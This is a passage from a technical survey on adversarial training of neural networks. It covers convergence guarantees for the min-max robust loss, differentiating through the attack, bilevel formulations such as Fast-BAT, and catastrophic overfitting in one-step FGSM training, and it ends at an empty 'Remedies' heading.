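The inner problem is easier when the perturbation set is small because the loss then stays close to its low-order Taylor expansion around the clean input, which is easy to maximise. Wang and colleagues remark that the problem becomes more concave as ε shrinks, but this is not quite the reason, because the curvature of the loss at a given input does not depend on ε.

Ostrovskii and colleagues replace f(θ, δ) by its order-k expansion in δ alone and look for a stationary point of the resulting maximum. Order 0 is the clean loss, order 1 adds the slope in δ, and order 2 adds the curvature. For the true robust loss, they aim for a point where the gradient of its envelope has norm at most a.

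The proof compares the envelopes of two functions, the maximum of the expansion and the true maximum φ. If these functions differ by at most h at every setting of the weights, their proximal points (the minimizers in the definitions of the envelopes) are at most √(2h/ℓ) apart, so the envelope gradients differ by at most √(8ℓh). For an expansion of order k, h is at most ρₖD^(k+1)/(k+1)!, where D is the Euclidean diameter of the perturbation set and ρₖ bounds how fast the k-th derivative in δ changes. A separate argument, which uses only how much the weight gradient can vary across the set, gives a bound proportional to LθxD.

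The table lists the resulting conditions, leaving out small corrections to ℓ. Δ is the initial robust loss minus its minimum, or minus the lowest clean loss for order 0.

| Order | Diameter D at most | Weight updates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | a / (24·Lθx) | 300·ℓΔ/a² |
| 1 | a / (200·min(Lθx, √(ℓρ₁))) | (3 + Lθx²/(ℓρ₁))·(700·ℓΔ/a² + 1) |
| 2 | about 0.8·(a²/(ℓρ₂))^(1/3) | proportional to 1/a⁴ |

Order 2 allows much larger perturbation sets when a is small, but the set must be a Euclidean ball, because maximising a quadratic over a box is NP-hard in general. Each update also needs an iterative search for the maximum, which raises the total computation to the order of a^(−13/3). From order 3 on, the inner maximisation is NP-hard in general.

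When Lθx² is below ℓρ₁, the order-1 algorithm maximises the linear expansion exactly and then uses the ordinary weight gradient at that perturbation. For a box centred on the clean input, this is FGSM training without a random start, so the theorem guarantees that FGSM training reaches a nearly stationary point of φ if the box is small enough. But in this regime the diameter must be below a/(200·Lθx), and at that size the order-0 condition also holds, so ordinary training on clean images would also suffice. Ostrovskii and colleagues describe the gain from order 0 to order 1 as marginal.

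Their conditions are also close to the best possible in the worst case. An example is f(θ, δ) = θδ with δ between −D/2 and D/2. The zeroth-order expansion around δ = 0 is zero for every θ, so every θ is a stationary point of the expansion. The true robust loss is (D/2)|θ|, whose slope has magnitude D/2 except at θ = 0. Since Lθx is 1 here, the error is LθxD/2, and a better analysis cannot remove it.

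#### The size of the box for images

Ostrovskii and colleagues name adversarial training as a prominent application because perturbations must be small to remain imperceptible. But a perturbation that is small in each pixel need not be small in Euclidean distance. For example, the CIFAR-10 box with ε = 8/255 has a diameter of about 3.5.

With a target of a = 0.1 and Lθx, ℓ, ρ₁ and ρ₂ set to 1 for illustration, order 0 allows a diameter of 0.0042, about 830 times smaller than the actual one. Each pixel could move by only a hundredth of one step on the 0 to 255 scale. Order 1 allows 0.0005, about 7,000 times smaller. Even if a sharper proof replaced the factors 24 and 200 with 1, the box would still be 35 times too large.

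Order 2 does not apply to the box. For an ℓ2 ball it allows a diameter of 0.17, while the usual radius on CIFAR-10 gives a diameter of 1. That is much closer, but the theorem then requires on the order of 10¹³ weight updates, assuming an initial loss of 2.3, weight gradients of length at most 1 and a failure probability of 10%. Training for 200 epochs takes about 78,000 updates.

These constants are guesses, and a real network may have a much smaller Lθx. With D = 3.5, the order-0 theorem bounds the norm of the envelope gradient by about 83·Lθx. That norm never exceeds R, the norm of the longest weight gradient, so the theorem is informative only if Lθx is below about R/83.

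The experiments suggest that the perturbation box used in practice is too large for low-order approximations of the robust loss. In Wang and colleagues' tests, a CIFAR-10 network trained on clean images had 89.4% accuracy without an attack and 0.0% under PGD-20. The FGSM-trained network of Mądry and colleagues did no better under PGD. Low accuracy does not rule out a stationary point of the robust loss, but at this radius neither the clean loss nor its linear expansion is a good substitute for that loss.

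## What does training minimise if the attack itself counts as part of the loss?

The convergence proofs above compare the attack with the true maximum, and they need either a small value gap τ, which nobody can compute for a deep network, or assumptions that networks violate. Fiez and colleagues avoid the comparison by fixing the attacker's algorithm A and minimising the algorithmic loss g(θ) = f(θ, A(θ)) instead, so their analysis doesn't need τ. If the attacker has several algorithms, or one algorithm with several random starts, g is the expected value of the highest loss among their results.

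### The term that standard training drops

The total gradient of g is the partial gradient plus a second term, DA(θ) · ∇δ f(θ, A(θ)), which standard training drops. This term multiplies the derivative of the attack's output with respect to the weights by the slope of the loss in the input. At an exact maximiser strictly inside the perturbation set, that slope is zero. At a maximiser on the edge of the box, the slope is nonzero for some pixels, but those pixels stay at their limits when the weights change slightly, so their entries in DA are zero. The second term is therefore zero in both cases, and the total gradient reduces to Danskin's formula for a single maximiser.

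The term also vanishes if the attack ignores the weights, because DA is then zero. It matters for attacks that stop partway. In the quadratic example from the first section, ½(θ − 1)² + θδ − ½δ², an attack that takes K gradient steps of size ½ from δ = 0 reaches (1 − 2⁻ᴷ)θ. The partial gradient is then (2 − 2⁻ᴷ)θ − 1 and the total gradient is (2 − 4⁻ᴷ)θ − 1, while the slope of the robust loss is 2θ − 1. Training settles where the gradient it follows is zero:

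| Attack steps K | Partial gradient | Total gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.571 |
| 2 | 0.571 | 0.516 |
| 3 | 0.533 | 0.504 |
| 4 | 0.516 | 0.501 |

Training with the total gradient gets closer to the true minimum at 0.5 than training with the partial gradient. Near a smooth peak, the value gap shrinks with the square of the attack's distance from the peak, while the partial gradient's error shrinks only in proportion to that distance.

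The dropped term also vanishes at a poor local maximum, so restoring it does not help there. In the problem from Ostrovskii and colleagues, f(θ, δ) = θδ − δ³/3, the attack stops at the local peak δ = √θ. The algorithmic loss is then g(θ) = (2/3)θ^(3/2), and the partial and total gradients both equal √θ. The collapse from θ = 1 to θ = 0 therefore minimises g but raises φ.

### The guarantee for smooth attacks

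Fiez and colleagues assume that f is bounded, that its slope is at most G, and that its first and second derivatives change at rates of at most L and ρ. They also assume that the attack is smooth. When the weights change, its output changes at a rate of at most G_A, and the matrix DA changes at a rate of at most L_A. With a single attack, g then has these bounds:

```
slope of g                ≤  G·(1 + G_A)
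smoothness constant of g  ≤  L·(1 + G_A)² + G·L_A
```

With several attacks, g is a maximum of smooth functions and therefore weakly convex, so the Moreau envelope argument applies to g instead of φ. Stochastic gradient descent along the total gradient takes a number of updates proportional to 1/a⁴ to find a point where the envelope's gradient has length about a. The bound has no floor, because the total gradient is a true subgradient of g. If the attacks use no randomness, a method that repeatedly solves a small subproblem needs only about 1/a³ gradient computations.

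The number of updates is also proportional to the smoothness constant of g and to the square of its slope bound, so it grows quickly with G_A and L_A. For K steps of plain gradient ascent with step size α, Fiez and colleagues prove these limits:

| Loss as a function of δ | G_A | L_A |
|---|---|---|
| any shape | (1 + αL)ᴷ | 4(ρ/L)·(1 + αL)²ᴷ |
| concave | αLK | (ρ/L)·(1 + αLK)³ |
| μ-strongly concave | L/μ | 4(ρ/L)·(L/μ)³ |

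The differences come from how one attack step affects a small change in the perturbation δ. Where the loss curves upwards in δ, a step can enlarge the change by a factor of up to 1 + αL. If the loss is concave in δ, a step does not enlarge the change. If the loss is strongly concave, a step shrinks the change, so the result does not depend on the number of steps.

With αL = 0.5 and ten attack steps, the general limit on G_A is 58. The bound on the number of updates grows with roughly the fourth power of this limit, which is a factor of about ten million here. A longer attack can therefore bring g closer to φ while weakening the guarantee for g.

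The second derivative of g grows exponentially with the number of attack steps when the attack starts near the border between two peaks. One example is f(θ, δ) = θδ − (δ² − 1)², with the attack starting at δ = 0 and taking steps of size 0.1. Near θ = 0, each step multiplies the distance from the start by about 1.4. The second derivative of g at θ = 0 is 209 for ten steps and about 175,000 for twenty. At exactly θ = 0, the attack stays at δ = 0, where the loss is −1, although the true maximum is 0. So g has a local minimum at a point where the attack fails, and this minimum gets narrower with every extra step.

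Fiez and colleagues believe that such growth is unavoidable in the worst case but rare in practice. To test this, they saved an MNIST network after 25, 50, 75 and 100 passes through the training data and attacked each saved version with 20 to 100 steps. The length of ∇g grew much more slowly than exponentially. This is evidence about the slope of g, but the number of updates also depends on its curvature, which they did not measure.

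### Why clipping breaks the proof

The clipping step in the PGD attack is not smooth. Fiez and colleagues give a counterexample using f(θ, δ) = θδ, with θ between 0 and 10 and δ between 0 and 1. One step of size α from δ = 0 reaches αθ, which is clipped to 1 if it is larger. The algorithmic loss is therefore αθ² up to θ = 1/α and θ beyond it. Its slope drops from 2 to 1 at θ = 1/α, which is within the allowed range if α is above 1/10.

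The robust loss in this example is the straight line φ(θ) = θ, so the kink comes entirely from the attack. Weak convexity excludes this kind of kink, so the Moreau envelope argument fails.

A weaker guarantee is still possible for an attack made of plain gradient steps and clipping. Clipping is continuous, so the attack's output is continuous if the loss is smooth. If the loss is also tame, so is g. The theorem of Davis and colleagues then applies, provided that each update follows a Clarke subgradient of g, but it gives no convergence rate.

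### A low algorithmic loss with a high robust loss

The guarantee for g includes no limit on φ − g. Consider again the one-weight logistic loss log(1 + exp(θx)) with x = 1 and ε = 1.2, whose robust loss is lowest at θ = 0. Now let the attack take a single raw gradient step of size 1 from the clean input:

| θ | Perturbation found | Algorithmic loss g | Robust loss φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
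| −1 | −0.27 | 0.393 | 0.798 |
| −3 | −0.14 | 0.074 | 1.037 |
| −10 | −0.0005 | 0.00005 | 2.127 |

As the weight becomes more negative, the classifier becomes more confident on the clean input, the input gradient shrinks, and the attack barely moves the input. Training with either the total or the partial gradient makes the weight more negative. The attack is smooth and never reaches the edge of its range, so the theorem applies on any bounded range of weights, and training minimises g by making the attack useless.

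### Experiments with total gradients

The simplest test by Fiez and colleagues is a toy generative adversarial network, in which a generator produces data and a discriminator tries to distinguish generated data from real data. The generator and discriminator are each a single number, θ and ω respectively, and the loss is −log(1 + exp(−θω)) − log 2. The generator should end at θ = 0, where the real data lie. The discriminator restarts at a random value before every generator update and then takes gradient steps of size 0.01.

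With ten discriminator steps and starts between −0.1 and 0.1, both gradients led to θ = 0, and the total gradient got there faster. With 100 steps and starts between −0.5 and 1, neither gradient brought θ to 0, though the total gradient ended much closer. With 1,000 steps, both converged.

A first-order calculation explains the pattern. The starting values of ω in the wider range average 0.25, and 100 steps add about 0.5θ. The average partial gradient is therefore zero when 0.25 + 0.5θ = 0, which gives θ = −0.5. The total gradient also includes the effect of θ on ω, which doubles the second term and moves the zero to θ = −0.25. With 1,000 steps, the two solutions are closer to zero, at −0.05 and −0.025.

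Fiez and colleagues trained a convolutional network on MNIST for 100 passes through the data, in batches of 50 and with a learning rate of 0.0001. The attack took ten gradient steps of size 4, without signs or projection, so that it would fit the theory. They compared training along the total gradient, training along the partial gradient and training without an attack, with five runs each.

Both forms of adversarial training gave much higher accuracy under attack than ordinary training, and training with the total gradient gave the highest. It remained the most accurate against gradient ascent with 5, 10, 20 and 40 steps, and against attacks that used Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each pixel.

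Several features of the set-up limit what follows from this:

- Without projection, the attack has no ε. How far it moves depends on the size of the input gradient, so a network can weaken it by saturating its loss, as in the logistic example.
- Most of the test attacks used raw gradients too, and would have the same weakness. Adam largely corrects for small gradients, but its steps added up to 0.04 per pixel, compared with the ε of 0.3 that Mądry and colleagues used on MNIST.
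- The network has ReLU and max-pooling units, so its loss does not meet the smoothness assumptions of the theorem.

The experiment therefore supports the narrower claim that the dropped term can be large enough to matter for a ten-step attack.

*Adversarial Regularization as Stackelberg Game* (Zuo, Liang and colleagues, 2021) also differentiates through the attack, but perturbs the word embeddings of language models (the lists of numbers that represent words) to improve accuracy on clean text. The paper calls the extra term the "leader-follower interaction", after a game in which the leader moves first and anticipates the follower's reply. Zuo, Liang and colleagues use few attack steps because a strong attack can harm clean accuracy, so minimising g instead of φ is no drawback for them.

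Their method scored higher than every baseline on three translation tasks with little training data. Its BLEU scores, which measure overlap with reference translations, were 32.8, 36.8 and 39.7, against 31.6, 35.5 and 38.9 for the best baseline on each task. The baselines lack the term but also differ from the method in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the term's effect.

Differentiating through the attack takes more computation. Fiez and colleagues estimate that the total gradient takes at most twice as much computation as evaluating g. The computer must also store every attack step, so memory use grows in proportion to the number of steps.

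### Attacks with sign steps

Standard adversarial training uses sign steps, for which the theory of smooth attacks fails. When the attack's starting point is fixed, the partial gradient equals the gradient of g for almost all weights, but g can jump where a slope changes sign.

Take f(θ, δ) = θδ − δ³/3 again, with δ between −2 and 2, and let the attack take one sign step of size 2 from δ = 0. The slope there is θ, so the attack returns δ = 2 for positive θ and δ = −2 for negative θ:

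```
g(θ) =  2θ − 8/3    for θ > 0
g(θ) = −2θ + 8/3    for θ < 0
```

The slope of g is 2 on the right and −2 on the left, so training moves towards θ = 0 from both sides and stays near it. With a learning rate of 0.01, the weight can alternate between 0.01 and −0.01, while the recorded loss alternates between −2.65 and 2.69. The robust loss at θ = 0 is 8/3, compared with a minimum of 2/3 at θ = 1. The gradient of g is correct at every update, but it doesn't reflect the jump of 16/3 at θ = 0, which the weight keeps crossing. None of the convergence theorems covers g, because they all require continuity.

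The size of a jump depends on how much the loss curves between the start and end of the attack step. The sign for a pixel flips where the loss's slope in that pixel passes through zero. If the slope stayed at zero out to both edges, moving the pixel to either edge would give the same loss. This is the case in logistic regression, so g has no jumps there, and FGSM is exact. With PGD's smaller steps, a single flip moves a pixel only a short distance through a region where its slope is nearly zero, so the immediate jump is smaller, although later steps can enlarge it.

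#### Random starts

Random starts spread the jumps out. Let the start in the same example be uniform on [−2, 2], and let the attack take one sign step of size 4, which reaches an edge from any start. For θ between 0 and 4, the slope at a start u is θ − u², so the attack goes to δ = 2 if u lies between −√θ and √θ and to δ = −2 otherwise. The probability of going to δ = 2 is √θ/2. Averaging over the starts gives

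```
average g(θ)              =  (8/3 − 2θ)·(1 − √θ)
slope of average g        =  3√θ − 2 − 4/(3√θ)
average partial gradient  =  2√θ − 2
```

The average loss no longer jumps at θ = 0, although its curve is still infinitely steep just to the right of zero. But the average partial gradient is no longer the gradient of the average loss. At θ = 0.25, the average partial gradient is −1, while the average loss has a slope of −3.17. As θ rises, more starts lead to δ = 2, where the loss is lower for these weights, and this lowers the average loss. No single partial gradient includes this effect, because for almost every start a tiny change in θ leaves the perturbation unchanged.

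Training with the partial gradient stays near θ = 1, while the average g is lowest at θ = 1.16. The bias happens to help here because θ = 1 is also the minimum of the robust loss. In general, the two errors need not cancel, and automatic differentiation can't supply the missing part of the gradient because it assigns the sign function a derivative of zero.

#### Attacks without signs

The evidence that smoother attacks are weaker depends on how they are implemented. In the CIFAR-10 comparison by Yang and colleagues, seven raw-gradient steps left the network with 44.54% accuracy, against 43.19% for sign steps. They attribute the difference partly to clipping after every step, which discards most of the information about the gradient's size. Their alternative, which lets a hidden perturbation grow beyond the box and clips only the copy that enters the network, lowered accuracy to 42.88%.

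The advantage was greater with ε = 16/255. On one ResNet-18, accuracy was 14.19% under PGD with signs, 19.11% with raw gradients and 13.37% with the hidden perturbation. An attack can therefore be continuous in the weights without being weaker, if the network's activations are smooth. Clipping still introduces kinks. The step-size search also included values in the thousands because raw input gradients are so small, so αL can be large and the worst-case bound (1 + αL)ᴷ soon becomes too large to be useful.

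### The bilevel view

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting and Advancing Fast Adversarial Training Through the Lens of Bi-Level Optimization*, write adversarial training as a bilevel problem, an optimisation problem whose objective depends on the solution of another. The upper level chooses weights to minimise the training loss at the attacked input, and the lower level chooses the perturbation that best serves the attacker's own objective. If that objective is the training loss itself, the bilevel problem is the usual min-max problem, as *Perturbed Gradient Descent via Convex Quadratic Approximation for Nonconvex Bilevel Optimization* (2025) also notes.

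The attacker may maximise something other than the training loss, such as the margin that Robey and colleagues recommend. The input gradient of the training loss then need not vanish where the attacker's objective peaks, so the dropped term can remain even when the attack is perfect. For example, suppose the training loss is ½(θ − 1)² + θδ and the attacker maximises −(δ − θ)², which gives δ = θ. The partial gradient is 2θ − 1, but the loss after the attack is ½(θ − 1)² + θ², whose slope is 3θ − 1. Training with the partial gradient settles at θ = 1/2, but the loss after the attack is lowest at θ = 1/3.

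#### One-step training as a bilevel problem

Zhang and colleagues use this view to analyse Fast-AT, which attacks with one sign step from a random start z. They show that this step exactly solves a simplified lower-level problem, which replaces the loss with a linear function with slopes of ±1 and adds a penalty (λ/2)‖δ − z‖², where λ = 1/α. The derivative of the sign is zero almost everywhere, so the total gradient for this problem reduces to the ordinary Fast-AT update. They doubt that any gradient method can have strong guarantees on a problem with such a discrete operation.

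Their own method, Fast-BAT, replaces the signs with the actual input gradient, so the response of the attack no longer vanishes:

```
δ*     =  clip( z + (1/λ)·∇δ f(θ, z) )
Dδ*    =  (1/λ)·(mixed second derivative of f in θ and δ),
          for pixels strictly inside their limits; 0 for the rest
```

They derive the lower formula from the conditions for a constrained optimum, because the chain rule is not valid where clipping has a kink. The formula has the same pattern as the chain rule, since the derivative of clipping is 1 inside the limits and 0 outside. The response is still undefined at a pixel that has only just reached its limit. Their formula also evaluates the mixed derivative at δ*, whereas differentiating the closed form for δ* evaluates it at z.

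The table shows accuracies in per cent, averaged over ten runs, for an 18-layer residual network trained on CIFAR-10 for 20 epochs. Each network is tested against AutoAttack at the ε it was trained with. Gradient alignment is a penalty that keeps input gradients similar across the box.

| Training | Clean, ε = 8/255 | AutoAttack, ε = 8/255 | Clean, ε = 16/255 | AutoAttack, ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
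| Fast-AT | 82.39 | 41.87 | 44.15 | 12.49 |
| Fast-AT with gradient alignment | 79.71 | 43.24 | 58.29 | 17.97 |
| two-step PGD | 81.97 | 41.73 | 68.04 | 15.40 |
| Fast-BAT | 79.97 | 45.19 | 68.16 | 18.79 |

Fast-BAT had the highest robust accuracy at both radii but lost about two points of clean accuracy at the smaller radius. Fast-BAT took 61.4 seconds per epoch, compared with 23.1 for Fast-AT and 75.3 with gradient alignment.

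It is less clear that Fast-BAT's results come from using the total gradient. The two parts of a total gradient have equal weights, but Fast-BAT gives them separate learning rates, α₁ for the partial gradient and α₂ for the response term. The recommended setting, α₂/λ = 0.1·α₁ with λ = 255/5000 at the smaller radius, makes α₂ about 200 times smaller than α₁, so the updates do not follow the gradient of the stated objective. Fast-BAT's attack is also different, since it uses raw gradients and a preliminary gradient step that supplies z. Zhang and colleagues report that a suitable α₂ helps prevent the sudden collapse of robustness that affects one-step training, so the response term may have some effect of its own.

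They also prove that Fast-BAT converges to a stationary point or its neighbourhood at a rate of 1/√T. The proof assumes limits on the bias of the gradient estimate. This bias is hard to control because the response term multiplies two derivatives from the same batch.

#### Implicit gradients

The implicit function theorem can also supply the attack's response. It gives the rate at which an exact maximiser moves with θ, without following the attack's steps. In the quadratic example, this rate is 1, while the output of a single attack step of size ½ moves at a rate of ½. Combining the implicit rate with the perturbation after that one step gives a gradient of 2θ − 1, which is exactly the slope of φ. Differentiating through the step instead gives 1.75θ − 1, the slope of g.

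The implicit method brings the partial gradient closer to the gradient of the robust loss, at least near a well-rounded peak. It needs the loss to curve downwards in δ, which the cross-entropy of a ReLU network does not do, so Fast-BAT adds the penalty λ to provide that curvature.

In some problems, the truncated process is itself the target. *Adversarial Attacks in Weight-Space Classifiers* (2025) studies classifiers that first fit a small network to each input and then classify that network's weights. An attacker has to differentiate through a fitting process that stops early, and differentiating through the actual steps gave stronger attacks than implicit gradients. The better method for training therefore depends on whether the aim is a low φ or a low g.

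### Recent attempts

Standard practice is still to treat the PGD perturbation as a constant when computing the weight gradients. *ExGrad* (2026), a method that combines gradients from clean and attacked images, does this.

In *Lower-Level Agnostic Bilevel Optimization*, Qiu, Khanduri and Liu (2026) estimate how an attack's perturbation responds to changes in the weights, without seeing the attack's inner workings. They change one weight, run the attack again and divide the change in the perturbation by the change in the weight. They prove convergence at a rate of 1/T, or 1/√T with noisy gradients, if the attack's error shrinks geometrically and the attacker's objective satisfies a Polyak-Łojasiewicz-type condition. They report competitive results on several tasks, including adversarial training.

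As written, the algorithm runs the attack once per weight for every update, and a ResNet-18 has about eleven million weights. The estimate is also unreliable when the attack takes sign steps from a fixed start. The measured change is usually zero, but if a sign flips between the two runs, the estimate is a finite jump divided by a tiny change in the weight. In the min-max case, the response term that these runs estimate shrinks as the attack improves.

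A defence against harmful fine-tuning of released models involves the same approximation. The attacker changes the weights with K gradient steps, and the defender trains the model so that these steps achieve little. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) bounds the error from ignoring how the attack responds to the original weights. Relative to the length of the full gradient, the error is at most (1 − αM)⁻ᴷ − 1, where α is the attacker's step size and M is an upper bound on the curvature of the attacker's loss. With 100 steps, this is about 11% for αM = 0.001 and 173% for αM = 0.01. The approximation is safe when the attack moves the weights only a little, whether or not it gets close to a maximum.

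## How much does the accuracy of the attack matter when real networks are trained?

The convergence bounds suggest that a value gap τ as small as a few hundredths could ruin the guarantee. In experiments on trained networks, the accuracy of the attack matters less than the bounds suggest for attacks of several steps, and more for single-step attacks.

### Restarting the attack

Mądry and colleagues used the restarts described earlier to argue that the inner problem is tractable. They ran 100,000 restarts per image on five test images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10, continuing each run until the loss stopped rising. The final losses were tightly concentrated for both networks trained on clean images and adversarially trained ones. In a smaller test of 20 runs, they plotted the loss after every step. The loss levelled off after a few steps, and the curves stayed close together, especially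 on CIFAR-10.

The perturbations that produced these similar losses were far apart. Their typical distance works out to about 1.4 for the CIFAR-10 box, where the largest possible distance is 3.5. The loss dipped only to a limited extent between two maxima and stayed well above its value at a random point. Some of the perturbations had a negative dot product with the gradient at the clean image, so a single gradient step from that image would have moved away from them.

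The 100,000 restarts can't rule out a higher global maximum, but they limit how often a random start would lead to one. If a random start led to a higher peak with probability p, all 100,000 runs would miss it with probability (1 − p)^100,000. That probability is below 5% when p exceeds 0.00003, so any higher peaks on these images probably attract fewer than 3 in 100,000 random starts.

In a space with thousands of dimensions, many random starts can still miss a higher peak. Suppose the starts that lead to one fill a box covering 99% of each pixel's range. On CIFAR-10, with 3,072 pixel values, this box holds only 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ of the perturbation set's volume, so 100,000 random starts would almost certainly miss it. On MNIST, with 784 pixels, it holds about 0.04% of the volume, and about 38 of the starts would land in it. The same experiment is therefore much stronger evidence against such a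 peak on MNIST than on CIFAR-10.

The restarts also test a better attack than the one used in training. They ran until the loss levelled off, whereas CIFAR-10 training takes seven steps from one start. That seven-step attack is clearly weaker than a twenty-step one.

A more direct check exists for small networks. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, trained MNIST networks with two small convolutional layers and one layer of 100 units at ε = 0.3. They then used integer programming to find the exact share of test images that no perturbation of size 0.1 can flip:

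| Training | Accuracy under PGD, ε = 0.1 | Exact robust accuracy, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 40-step PGD | 97.66% | 96.7% |
| FGSM with a random start | 97.53% | 96.8% |

The test attack ran for 50 steps from each of ten random starts, and it missed an adversarial example on about 1% of the images for one network and 0.7% for the other. These error rates are small, but they count missed label changes rather than shortfalls in the loss, and they were measured at a third of the training radius. The exact computation was too large to finish at ε = 0.3.

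### The collapse of one-step training

The one-step row in that table looks like an argument against careful attacks. FGSM training needs two gradient computations per update, compared with 41 for training against 40-step PGD, and here it gave almost the same exact robustness. On CIFAR-10, however, one-step training often fails suddenly. Wong and colleagues named the failure catastrophic overfitting: within a short stretch of training, accuracy under PGD falls to about 0%, even on the training images. (Robust overfitting, by contrast, is a gradual decline on test images.)

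Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, followed one collapse closely. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with FGSM at ε = 8/255 and measured it on the test images. The collapse came around epoch 23:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| accuracy under PGD | 40.1% | 0.0% |
| accuracy under FGSM | 43.5% | 86.7% |
| gradient alignment | 0.95 | 0.05 |

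Gradient alignment is the average cosine similarity between the input gradient at the clean image and at a random point in the perturbation set. It equals 1 if the loss is linear over the set, in which case FGSM solves the inner problem exactly. A value near 0 means the gradient at the clean image gives almost no information about the gradient elsewhere in the set.

The training loss does not reveal the collapse, because FGSM training evaluates the loss only at FGSM inputs. Until the collapse, the average loss under PGD was never more than 1.05 times the average loss under FGSM. Afterwards, the FGSM inputs became easy for the network, while PGD fooled it on every test image. Since a misclassified image has a cross-entropy of at least log 2, the robust loss on the test set was then at least 0.69. Training had greatly reduced the algorithmic loss g but undone its earlier progress on the robust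 loss φ.

The experiments of Robey and colleagues show the same pattern. Their FGSM-trained ResNet-18 reached 42.64% accuracy under ten-step PGD at best and 1.49% at the end of training. At the end it classified 94.22% of FGSM-altered images correctly but only 75.43% of clean ones, so the FGSM perturbations were raising its accuracy instead of lowering it. Mądry and colleagues saw the same effect in their FGSM-trained networks and call it label leaking. FGSM computes its perturbation from the correct label and can produce only a restricted set of perturbations, so the network can learn to respond to the perturbation itself.

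#### A one-weight collapse

A single weight is enough to reproduce the sequence of early progress followed by collapse. Let

```
f(θ, δ) = δ − θδ³,   with δ in [−1, 1]
```

The slope in δ at the clean input is 1 for every θ, so FGSM always returns δ = 1 and the algorithmic loss is 1 − θ. Its gradient in θ is always −1, so training raises θ at a constant rate.

| θ | FGSM loss g | Robust loss φ | Worst δ |
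|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/3 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| 4/3 | −0.33 | 0.33 | 0.5 and −1 |
| 2 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| 3 | −2 | 2 | −1 |

Up to θ = 1/3, FGSM is exact. After that, the slope at δ = 1 turns negative and FGSM overshoots the peak. The robust loss still keeps falling for a while, because the same weight change also lowers the loss at the peak. Beyond θ = 4/3, the worst perturbation is at the opposite end of the interval, which FGSM never selects, and φ rises as fast as g falls.

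PGD with small steps and a uniformly random start does better. Training settles at θ = 0.87, where 19% of the starts end at δ = −1, the rest end at the interior peak, and the weight gradients cancel on average. The robust loss there is 0.41, not far above the minimum of 0.33. Most starts reach the true maximum, which is the interior peak, but the 19% that end at δ = −1 push θ downwards and keep training short of θ = 4/3, where φ is lowest.

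#### What changes inside the network

Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced the collapse in a network with a single convolutional layer of four filters, trained with FGSM at ε = 10/255. After the collapse, one filter had become a variant of the Laplace filter, an edge detector that amplifies fine-grained noise. Its weights kept growing while the other filters changed much less. Setting this filter to zero raised the gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71, roughly its value before the collapse.

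On a clean image, most of the ReLU units behind the filter are off. Small random noise switches nearly half of them on because the filter amplifies it. A unit that is off contributes nothing to the input gradient, so the gradient at the clean image leaves out most of the units that determine the loss a short distance away.

For a network with one filter whose patches all have equal output weight, the gradient alignment is at most √(p/q), where p is the share of units that are on at the clean image and q is the share that are on at the noisy one. With p = 1% and q = 50%, this bound is 0.14.

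The same analysis helps explain why one-step training works at first. Andriushchenko and Flammarion prove that, with random initial weights and in the limit of many filters and image patches, the alignment in this kind of network is at least 0.5 for every ε. A ResNet-18 starts with an alignment of 0.85. The nonlinearity has to develop during training before the network can benefit from it. However, they could not find particular filters responsible for the collapse in the ResNet-18, so the detailed mechanism has direct support only in the small network.

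### Why random starts and shorter steps help

Wong and colleagues found that FGSM from a random start could avoid the collapse. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for ε = 8/255, in per cent. The test attack is again PGD with 50 steps and ten restarts.

| Training attack | Clean | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| one step of 8/255 from the clean image | 85.18 | 0.00 |
| the same, stopped before the collapse | 71.14 | 38.86 |
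| one step of 8/255 from a random start | 85.32 | 44.01 |
| one step of 10/255 from a random start | 83.81 | 46.06 |
| one step of 16/255 from a random start | 86.05 | 0.00 |
| seven-step PGD | 82.46 | 50.69 |

The best one-step run took 12 minutes and the PGD run took 69. Wong and colleagues conclude that rough solutions of the inner problem are enough for training. The table only partly supports this, since PGD training is 4.6 points more robust and a change of step size brings the one-step method's robustness back to zero.

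They argue that the random start helps because it lets the training inputs cover the whole perturbation set instead of only its corners. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by running ten-step PGD training and moving every finished perturbation to a corner of the set. Robust accuracy was 50.64%, against 50.48% for ordinary PGD training, a difference within the variation between runs. Variety among the perturbations therefore can't be what prevents the collapse.

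They propose instead that the random start helps because it shortens the perturbation. After a random start and a step of size α, with clipping, the average Euclidean length of the perturbation in d pixels is at most

```
√d · √( ε²/3 + α²/2 − α³/(6ε) )
```

For α = 1.25ε this is 0.89·ε√d, whereas FGSM from the clean image always has length ε√d. A shorter perturbation stays closer to the region where the linear approximation holds. If the shorter length is the only benefit of the random start, plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 should do about as well. With early stopping, it reached 45.35% accuracy under PGD, compared with 45.60% for the random start and 36.35% for plain FGSM with the full step. *Revisiting and Exploring Efficient Fast Adversarial Training via LAW* (2023) similarly reports no collapse with a step of 4/255.

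*Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* gives a different explanation, that random starts help the network recover once a collapse has begun. To test this, the paper removes the random starts and instead runs PGD training for a few batches whenever a collapse occurs. The network then collapsed and recovered several times and ended up robust, while ordinary training with random starts collapsed permanently after about 15,000 batches. In both explanations, randomness itself is not essential. They could both be true, since shorter perturbations might make collapses rarer and occasional accurate attacks might undo them.

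Random starts and shorter steps do not remove the underlying problem. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), random starts delayed the collapse on CIFAR-10 from about epoch 20 to about epoch 70. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that random starts raised the largest workable radius from 6/255 to 9/255, but that accuracy under PGD was 0% at 10/255. A drawback of shorter steps is that the network trains only on perturbations inside a smaller box.

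### Remedies

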